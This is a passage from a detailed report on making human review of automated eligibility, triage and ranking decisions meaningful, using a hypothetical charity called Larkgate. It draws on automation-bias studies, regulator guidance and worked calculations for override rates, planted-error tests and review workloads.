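
Loss of skill takes longer to appear. After two years of approving scores, a caseworker may find it hard to judge urgency from the file alone, and a new colleague may never have learned how. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites older research on automation in which people's skills deteriorated and the tasks left to them became harder. The newer studies barely cover this because an experiment that lasts an hour can't detect it.

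### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was very high, the screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

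A technical fault then corrupted some of the data behind the scores, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high and others too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

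Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the families marked for a mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake. The two rates are close, although not all the investigations of families marked by mistake were errors, since the score was only one reason to investigate.

The researchers give two likely reasons for the good results. The screeners could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Nobody tested either explanation. Also, most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong.

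The type of error probably mattered too. Someone who reads the file can notice a corrupted score because it contradicts the file, but a bad rule creates no such contradiction. The rule at Larkgate penalised applicants for having no landlord's letter, and the one in Michigan averaged people's wages.

### Approval with a click

Some organisations hardly review their systems' decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that rate, a caseworker could sign all of Larkgate's 1,200 monthly applications in 24 minutes. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

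Evidence from UK employers suggested that many managers using recruitment software read the answers of high-scoring candidates but rejected low-scoring ones almost automatically, according to *Meaningful human involvement* by the ICO, the UK regulator. Most employers the ICO engaged with believed that the software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates.

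In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person issued them. A single process can therefore include meaningful human involvement for successful candidates but not for rejected ones.

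The Polish, Cigna and ICO cases show that an organisation can't rely on its own description of its process. They attracted attention because something looked wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common token review is.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A good reviewer should make the combination better than either. Measured in standard deviations, which make results from different tasks comparable, the shortfall was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with AI still outperformed people alone, by 0.64.

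When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Combining the two also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content, which is mildly encouraging for using AI to draft appeals.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later automated review by the same team, covers generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checks, so individual entries may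 be wrong. Still, two largely separate sets of studies show the same pattern, which makes it hard to dismiss.

An organisation that compares reviewers who use AI with reviewers who don't will usually see an improvement with AI, and may not notice that its reviewers are making the system's output worse. Making the output worse is not enough reason to remove the reviewers, because accuracy isn't the only reason to give an applicant a hearing.

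Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. At Larkgate, software could check dates and add up arrears while a caseworker judged how urgent the case was. The finding is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may simply be better suited to people and AI working together.

### Checking text from a language model

Reviewers catch some errors in text much more easily than others. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but did not fit the definitions participants had been given. A programme manager would probably notice a mistyped figure in Larkgate's funder report, but could easily miss that a figure counts cases rather than people.

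A supporting reference can make a wrong statement harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

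The researchers then looked at cases in which the physician had been right and the model wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the cases with persuasive sources may also have been harder. But the physicians had opened and rated the sources, as a careful reviewer should, and were still misled.

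People who check a system's answer online can also miss its errors, because someone who starts from a finished answer tends to look for pages that agree with it. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

None of these experiments asked anyone to approve a letter or an appeal. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, much of the research on oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and much of the rest is conceptual. The results are a reasonable guide to how well people check facts in a draft, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a reviewer would notice a cold tone or a missing paragraph.

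### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Managers often judge review by the override rate because their software already records it. The rate depends on three things that the software doesn't record. With the same symbols as before (*e* for the system's error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change),

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

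Very different situations can produce the same number. In each row below, Larkgate's caseworkers change 60 of 1,200 outputs, an override rate of 5%.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs changed | Detection rate | Errors left after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, attentive reviewers | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 12 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 300 | 45 | 15 | 15% | 270 |
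| Good system, reviewers who follow hunches | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 108 |

In the last row, the caseworkers leave more errors than they started with.

A high rate of disagreement is no more reassuring than a low one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In the food stamp test, caseworkers said they had followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and this hardly varied with its quality, so their rate of disagreement reflected their own habits more than the chatbot's errors. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They also rejected a lot of good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even with a chatbot that was always right.

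The override rate is more useful once an organisation knows roughly how often its system is wrong. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so the detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. In Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, a test of 459 questions about food stamps, the top model on the leaderboard gets 77% right. If a charity used a system with that accuracy and its staff changed 2% of the answers, they could have caught at most 2 in every 23 errors, or about 9%. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, the same override rate could mean that staff caught every error.

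A charity therefore needs to measure its own error rate, using cases where it already knows the right answer. It can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting errors among the cases they see.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can judge an algorithm's advice, but that people mostly lack this ability: they follow bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell which is which.

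Green also argues that if people believe a human check makes a faulty system safe, an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. Green applies this to the common demand that staff override systems more often. An agency that needs staff to correct its system constantly should improve the system or stop using it, since the staff probably won't make the right corrections.

Oversight also shifts the blame for a system's errors onto the people who check its output. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief has also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

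As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight, which would not leave algorithms to run alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system, and the agency would have to keep monitoring how staff respond to it. The algorithm's role should be smaller the less trustworthy it is and the more discretion the decision needs. On this view, as on Huq's, software could check incomes for Larkgate but could not rank applicants on its own. Green would also withhold the score from caseworkers unless a test showed that it improved their decisions.

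Lazcoz and de Hert accept much of the same evidence and reach a milder conclusion. They call for wider governance, in which an organisation would use its data protection impact assessment to plan the review and to keep checking that it is meaningful. European law already requires this assessment for risky uses of personal data. Their approach is easier to adopt than the public approval Green proposes, especially for a charity with no elected council. But the organisation would be assessing itself, and the employers in the ICO's study had persuaded themselves that their reviews were real.

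The evidence from Allegheny County is the strongest against Green's argument. Green mentions it but gives more weight to studies in which oversight failed. Many of those studies come from courts, where a judge has to guess whether someone will reoffend and no document contains the answer. A caseworker who compares an income figure with a payslip has a much easier task. I think Green is right that a rule requiring "a human in the loop" is no evidence of safety, but too pessimistic about checks that reviewers can make against a record. Green's point about blame holds even where review works, because managers choose the system and the caseload.

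### What helped reviewers and what didn't

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so how an organisation sets up review should matter. Explaining the system's reasoning, the most popular remedy, is unreliable. Green cites experiments in which explanations didn't help people use predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

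The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to contradict this, because people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will raise their average score if the advice is usually right, but won't help them when it is wrong. Sources made the physicians more willing to accept advice. They accepted correct advice in 77% of cases when a source seemed to support it and in 34% when none did. A charity that tests explanations should therefore look separately at the cases where its system is wrong.

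Training and instructions to verify the output reduce automation bias but do not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews. In the emissions experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though a larger bonus might have. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. A single warning about the system's mistakes may therefore wear off quickly or go unnoticed.

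Some changes did improve detection:

- **Deciding first.** Experiments cited by Green found that people used advice better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing it. This is not enough by itself, since the physicians had also answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one.
- **Seeing both sides.** In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong. Over all questions, they did no better than people who hadn't read them.
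- **Being answerable.** Earlier research found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. To avoid discouraging overrides, a manager would have to ask about approvals too.
- **Choosing sceptical reviewers.** In the emissions experiment, people with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

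Access to the original records may matter more than any of these, but the evidence for it comes from Allegheny County, where nobody tested its effect separately. Larkgate could test it on old cases in which it knows some scores are wrong, giving half its caseworkers the score with a summary and the other half the score with the full application.

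## Reviewing cases before a decision takes effect and after a challenge

A caseworker who has the full application still needs time to read it and the power to act on what it contains. The review procedure determines whether caseworkers get both. An organisation may need one procedure for reviewing cases before a decision takes effect and another for reviewing them after a challenge.

### The ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement

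In its draft guidance on the UK's new rules, the ICO lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the result
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

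The organisation should apply these criteria to every decision about a person and keep a record of what the reviewer did. The ICO is stricter about timing and says the review *must* come before the organisation applies the decision.

Spot checks are therefore not enough. If Larkgate's caseworkers check one refusal in five, 320 out of 400 people still get a solely automated decision. Spot checks can reveal a faulty system, though, so they are worth doing as monitoring.

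The guidance is still a draft. The consultation on it ran from March 31 to May 29, 2026, according to the ICO (2026). The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026, and it had not appeared by early December. The previous version will stay available until the final version is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Larkgate can already design its process around the draft because the law is in force, but it should check the criteria again when the final version comes out.

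An Austrian court has considered what makes human involvement real. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the factors that counted against a finding of solely automated processing. Advisers had training in independent assessment, routinely examined the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. Decisions were moderated, and there was a right to independent review. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it is a useful reminder to talk to the applicant, which is easy to leave out of an on-screen process.

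### Reviewing a refusal step by step

Suppose Larkgate's system first checks who qualifies for the hardship fund and then ranks those who do. In one month, it recommends refusing 400 of the 1,200 applicants because they don't meet the fund's conditions. A caseworker could review each of these refusals in six steps:

1. **Read the file.** The caseworker sees the application, documents and letters, but not the system's recommendation or an AI summary.
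2. **Make a provisional decision.** The caseworker records "qualifies", "does not qualify" or "can't tell", and the fact that matters most.
3. **See the recommendation.** The screen now shows what the system recommends, its main reasons, and the data it used.
4. **Settle any difference.** The caseworker goes back to the document in dispute, and calls the applicant if a fact is missing.
5. **Decide.** The caseworker accepts the application, refuses it or passes it to a senior colleague. Each option takes the same number of clicks.
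6. **Record and release.** The software sends no letter until the record is complete.

The order of the steps matters because people who have already seen a recommendation tend to accept it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests a similar order for tasks that aren't urgent. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that asking for a decision first also makes automation bias easier to detect. Suppose the provisional decisions at Larkgate differ from the recommendation in 60 of the 400 cases, but the final decisions differ in only 34 because caseworkers switched to the recommendation in the other 26. A senior colleague can reread those 26 files in about three and a half hours and judge whether the provisional or the final decision was right.

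The system saves no time on refusals if someone reads every file first, and it adds only a second opinion in these cases. If Larkgate can't spare the staff time, it could hide the recommendation in a random quarter of the cases and check whether caseworkers decide differently when they see it first.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that even the colours on a screen can lead a reviewer to accept a decision too quickly, so a proposed refusal shouldn't appear in a red box. It also recommends masking sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. Larkgate could hide an applicant's religion, but the reviewer would need to see an illness that makes eviction more dangerous.

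The checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. Reading an application in full takes ten minutes, but a caseworker who only has to decide whether someone qualifies might need eight. At eight minutes each, 400 refusals take about 53 hours to review. With a limit of 30 refusals a day, which is four hours of review, one caseworker needs 14 working days and two need seven.

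**Authority.** The caseworker's job description should state that they can overrule the system, and they need to believe that managers want them to. According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Larkgate's managers should therefore avoid targets for closed cases and tell caseworkers plainly that a wrongful refusal is a serious mistake, even if it saves the fund money.

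**The record.** The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, recommends a log of every override and the reasons for it. Larkgate should record agreements as well, because otherwise it can't tell whether anyone read the file. An entry could be this short:

> Provisional decision: qualifies, because the eviction notice on page 4 gives March 19. System: refuse, no evidence of a risk to the home. Final decision: qualifies. Cause of difference: the system did not read a photographed notice. Time on file: 9 minutes. Reviewer: J. Okafor.

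The cause is the most useful part of this entry, because Larkgate can now look for other applicants who sent photographed notices.

### What the review achieves and what it costs

Suppose 10% of the 400 recommended refusals are wrong, so 40 people who qualify would be turned away. How many of them are still refused depends on the detection rate. In the table, reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the 360 correct refusals. In the last row, one in ten refused applicants asks for a review, whether or not the refusal was right, and each review takes half an hour.

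| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left | Correct refusals overturned | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Every refusal, 30% detection rate | 12 | 28 | 18 | 53 |
| Every refusal, 80% detection rate | 32 | 8 | 18 | 53 |
| On request only, 80% detection rate | 3 | 37 | 2 | 20 |

If Larkgate reviews refusals only on request, 36 of the 40 wrongly refused people never reach a reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer could help only four. Reviewing every refusal instead, at the same 80% detection rate, takes 33 more hours and prevents about 29 more wrongful refusals, or roughly 70 minutes of work for each.

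Staff time is the smaller cost, however. At £20 an hour, 53 hours cost about £1,070. If all 18 people whose correct refusals were overturned received the average grant of £640, the fund would spend £11,520, enough to help 18 applicants who do qualify.

If the reviewers detect 30% of the errors, they correct 12 and make 18 new ones, so the total rises. To reduce it, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 3.3% of the correct refusals. If they detect 80% of the errors, that limit rises to 8.9%.

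These mistakes matter less for the council-funded £40 energy vouchers, because giving one applicant a voucher takes nothing from the others. Larkgate should therefore give applicants the benefit of the doubt more freely for vouchers than for grants.

### Eligibility

Eligibility is usually the easiest of the three tasks to review, because the conditions are written down and the applicant's documents often show whether they are met. The caseworker should check the condition the system found unmet, look at the document the system relied on, and ask whether that document is current.

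The system can help by picking out difficult cases. The EDPS describes a welfare system that alerts a human reviewer when income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or when hardship is undocumented. But the EDPS warns that a system may not detect when a case is beyond its abilities, so Larkgate shouldn't review only the cases the system marks as uncertain.

A review can itself burden the applicant. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. A DWP employee then looks at all the available information and decides each flagged case, according to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025). However, the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals for review, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by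 the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog. These groups were therefore more likely to have to find additional evidence, even though a person decided every flagged case.

The DWP also analyses whether the checks delay payments to people with legitimate requests. Larkgate could do the same by comparing how long different groups wait for a decision and how often caseworkers ask each group for more documents.

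### Triage, and helping first

In triage, the caseworker only has to decide how soon someone needs help, so the review can be much shorter. One minute is enough to spot an emergency, though not to refuse anyone. If 1,200 applications arrive over 21 working days, a duty caseworker has about 57 to check each day, which takes just under an hour. The form should ask directly when the applicant might have to leave and whether anyone is in danger, because a caseworker can't search a long application for a court date in one minute.

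The most dangerous mistake in triage is to mark an urgent case as routine. The EDPS recalls that in 2018 England's care regulator raised concerns about an AI symptom checker that had failed to detect signs of heart attacks. Current systems are far better, but reviewers still need to read the cases marked as routine as well as the urgent ones. Larkgate could let its software move a case up the list immediately, but allow only a caseworker to mark one as routine.

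Larkgate should help someone before fully reviewing their case if they would otherwise come to harm before the review could be finished, and if that harm would be much worse than helping someone who didn't need it. Suppose a woman writes at 5 p.m. that she has nowhere to sleep. A hostel room costs £70, and the full review can't happen until morning. If one in four people in her position turns out to have somewhere to stay, Larkgate spends £70 unnecessarily for every three people it keeps off the street.

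The duty caseworker should approve the room, even with only a few facts, because the legal limits on automated decisions would apply if the system approved it alone. Another caseworker should complete the review the next working day. If the woman did have somewhere to stay, Larkgate can stop further help but shouldn't ask her to repay the £70 unless she deliberately deceived it.

Helping someone before reviewing their case is less suitable for a £640 grant from a nearly empty fund, because the money may be gone when a more urgent case arrives. A small emergency reserve with a fixed limit per person avoids this problem.

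### Prioritisation, and sampling the bottom of the list

Caseworkers need to compare files to check whether a system has put them in the right order. Suppose 800 applicants qualify for a hardship fund and caseworkers have time to open only the top 300. To check the cut-off, they can take the 20 files just above it and the 20 just below, hide the ranks, shuffle the files and sort them again. If many files cross the cut-off, the system is making distinctions that caseworkers can't defend, and a person should compare the cases near the cut-off before anyone gets a grant.

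The other 500 files need a different check, because serious errors can occur anywhere among them:

1. Divide the 500 into five bands of 100 by rank.
2. Draw ten files at random from each band, so that the sample includes the very lowest.
3. Mix these 50 with 50 files from the top 300 and hide the ranks.
4. Ask caseworkers which applicants belong in the top group, and why.
5. Move up anyone the system ranked too low, and look for others with the same problem.

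Reading the 50 low-ranked files takes a little over eight hours. If five of them (10%) belong in the top group, that would suggest that about 50 of the 500 people are ranked too low. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, or roughly 22 to 107 people. If the next two months give the same result, the combined interval narrows to between 6% and 16%. Even if the first sample contained no errors, up to about 6% of the unopened files could still be wrong.

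The DWP checks its fraud model by having decision-makers examine a stratified random sample of requests for advances and comparing the results with those for requests that the model marked as high-risk. In 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample, according to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A comparison like this is most reliable if the decision-makers don't know which cases the model flagged.

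Sampling doesn't give the other 450 people a human review. The same problem is common in recruitment. In a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals cited by the ICO, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Larkgate has the same two options the ICO gives employers. It can have a caseworker read the remaining files, which would take 75 hours, or it can treat the low rankings as solely automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards. If the score uses health data, the law will usually allow only the first option.

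### Reviewing a decision after a challenge

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, describes what Larkgate would have to do if it instead let the system refuse applicants on its own and reviewed a refusal only when someone challenged it.

**Notice with reasons.** A general privacy notice isn't enough. The person must get a clear explanation of how the system reached this particular decision, what it means for them and how to challenge it. The explanation should cover the factors that contributed, whether the system profiled the person, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. Larkgate could write:

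> On March 4, a computer system decided that you do not qualify for our hardship fund. No caseworker has looked at your application. The system analysed your bank statements and estimated your income at £21,300, which is above our limit of £20,000. It used no information from other organisations. You will not get a grant unless this decision changes. If you think it is wrong, or there is something we should know, you can call us, reply to this letter or visit our office. You do not need new documents. A caseworker who can change the decision will read your whole application and answer within five working days, or sooner if you could lose your home before then.

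The law lets people give their side of the story, have a person review the decision and contest it. The ICO notes that a single challenge may involve all three. Few people will use formal wording such as "I request human intervention". If the applicant calls and says that £2,000 of the money was a loan from her sister, Larkgate should treat the call as a challenge and write down what she said.

The reviewer must be suitably qualified and have the authority to change the decision. They must see all the data and original facts that the system used, as well as anything the applicant has added. If a caseworker approved the refusal before it took effect, a different caseworker should handle the challenge.

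Shoosmiths asked whether an organisation could satisfy the law by correcting the data and running the system again. The ICO's draft, published later, suggests that this isn't enough, because a person has to review the decision. In the sister's case, rerunning the system would probably produce the right answer, since the corrected income is £19,300. But it wouldn't help an applicant who objects that the system ignored something important.

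The organisation must act without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. It can extend this by up to two months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person and explain why within the first month. For a request that arrives on March 10, the normal limit is April 10 and the extended limit is at most June 10. Both dates are too late for a tenant who faces eviction on March 19, so Larkgate should handle challenges in order of how soon the harm would occur.

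The charity also has to keep some money in reserve, because it can't pay people whose challenges succeed if the fund is empty. In the example above, 40 people challenge their refusals and reviewers overturn about five. At £640 each, Larkgate would need to reserve about £3,200 a month.

The applicant should get a reply that addresses what she said, and the file should show what the reviewer read, who they spoke to and why they changed or confirmed the decision. Spot checks can't replace this review, because the person affected has the right to human intervention and decides when to use it.

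### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An 80% detection rate would prevent 20 more wrongful refusals a month than a 30% rate, so Larkgate needs to know its own rate. It can measure this by planting wrong recommendations among the cases that caseworkers review. The EDPS recommends doing so regularly and recording reviewers' accuracy and speed, as long as the test doesn't affect real people or make reviewers perform worse. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

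A test could work like this:

1. Two experienced caseworkers choose closed cases with the names removed, or write synthetic ones, and agree on the right answer to each.
2. They attach a wrong refusal to 30 cases that qualify and a correct refusal to 60 that don't.
3. Over three months, these 90 cases go into the normal queue. Caseworkers know that tests take place but not which cases are tests.
4. The software blocks any letter or payment in a test case.
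5. A manager counts the wrong refusals that caseworkers caught and the correct ones they overturned.

The test needs the 60 correct refusals because a reviewer who overturned every refusal would otherwise get a perfect score. Larkgate should never plant an error in a live application, since a reviewer who missed it would refuse help to a real person. The test cases take eight minutes each, or 12 hours in total.

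Suppose caseworkers catch 12 of the 30 planted errors, a detection rate of 40% with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. At that rate, they would miss about 24 of the 40 wrongful refusals each month, though the number could plausibly be from 17 to 30. With 100 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 50%. Suppose they also overturn three of the 60 correct refusals, or 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%.

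These intervals are calculated as if the test cases were independent, so they understate the uncertainty if one caseworker catches nearly every planted error and another almost none. There are also too few results to judge individuals, since each of five caseworkers would see only six planted errors.

Counting the errors caught of each type may be more useful than counting the total. Suppose the test included ten wrong dates or amounts, ten missing facts and ten cases in which the system applied a bad rule correctly. If caseworkers caught nine, two and one respectively, they are good at comparing numbers with documents but rarely question the system's reasoning. More time would probably not fix that, but training with examples of bad rules might. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias.

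The test probably overstates the detection rate, because caseworkers who know about it may be more alert than usual and Larkgate can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Asking caseworkers to decide some cases without a recommendation, as the EDPS also suggests, would help preserve their skills and show how well they do without the system.

### What overturn rates can show

The override rate is ambiguous by itself, but the results of a planted-error test make it much more informative. If *r* is the override rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, the system's error rate is

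*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose caseworkers overturn 34 of the 400 recommended refusals, or 8.5%. With a detection rate of 40% and 5% of correct refusals overturned, the estimated error rate is (8.5 − 5) / (40 − 5), or 10%. If overrides rise to 12% while the caseworkers' performance stays the same, the estimate doubles to 20%, and Larkgate should look for a fault in the system. The estimate is rough, because with a detection rate between 25% and 58%, an override rate of 8.5% is consistent with an error rate of about 7% to 18%.

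Comparing caseworkers can also reveal problems, as long as the software assigns cases at random. If five people review 80 refusals each, they should each overturn about seven. The chance of a given caseworker overturning none is less than one in 1,000, so someone who overturns none is probably approving the refusals without reading them. The ICO recommends having a way to review a rogue reviewer's decisions again. For 80 cases, that would take about 11 hours.

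The ICO warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system may have a problem. But few successful challenges could mean either that the refusals are sound or that the people with the strongest cases never complained. To find out which, Larkgate can have a senior caseworker reread a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If the notices explain the reasons well, people who were wrongly refused should be more likely to object than others, so the sample should contain a smaller share of errors than the challenged cases. If the shares are the same, the notices aren't helping people recognise mistakes.

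### When to redesign or withdraw the system

The ICO expects organisations to document target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances but doesn't specify any numbers. Larkgate should set its limits before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves. These limits would suit the hardship fund:

| Result | What Larkgate should do |
| --- | --- |
| The whole interval for the detection rate is below 80% | Change the screen, workload or training, then test again |
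| Reviewers make more errors than they correct | Allow changes only for a named fact, and have a second person check them |
| More than 5% of recommended refusals are wrong | Redesign the system |
| Three overturned refusals in a month have the same cause | Fix the cause and reopen every past refusal that it affected |
| One group gets wrongful refusals at twice the rate of others | Suspend the recommendations until the cause is known |
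| After a redesign, more errors remain than when caseworkers decide alone | Withdraw the system |

On the figures above, Larkgate's process fails the first three tests. The upper end of the interval for its detection rate is 58%, caseworkers correct 16 wrongful refusals a month but overturn 18 correct ones, and 10% of the recommended refusals are wrong.

Adding a second reviewer is a common response, and the EDPS recommends more than one independent reviewer for decisions that seriously affect people. If two caseworkers each catch 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%, and the number of wrongful refusals left falls from 24 to about 14. But the second review takes another 53 hours a month, and two people with the same training will often miss the same errors. If either can overturn a refusal alone, they will also overturn more correct refusals, about 35 instead of 18. Larkgate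 would therefore need a rule for disagreements, such as passing the case to a senior colleague.

Better review doesn't remove the need for a better system. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't go into use until the organisation has dealt with the underlying risks. Larkgate can compare wrongful refusals with and without its system. With the system, 24 of these 400 applicants are still wrongly refused. If caseworkers would wrongly refuse only 20 without it, the recommendations are making things worse.

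An update can change which errors the system makes, so Larkgate should repeat the planted-error test after each update. It also needs a person who can stop the system at once without risking their job, and a plan for handling applications from the next day. Reading all 1,200 applications takes 200 hours a month, which the charity may not have. It could use the one-minute triage check to find the emergencies, have caseworkers read the other files in order of eviction date, and tell applicants that decisions will take longer.
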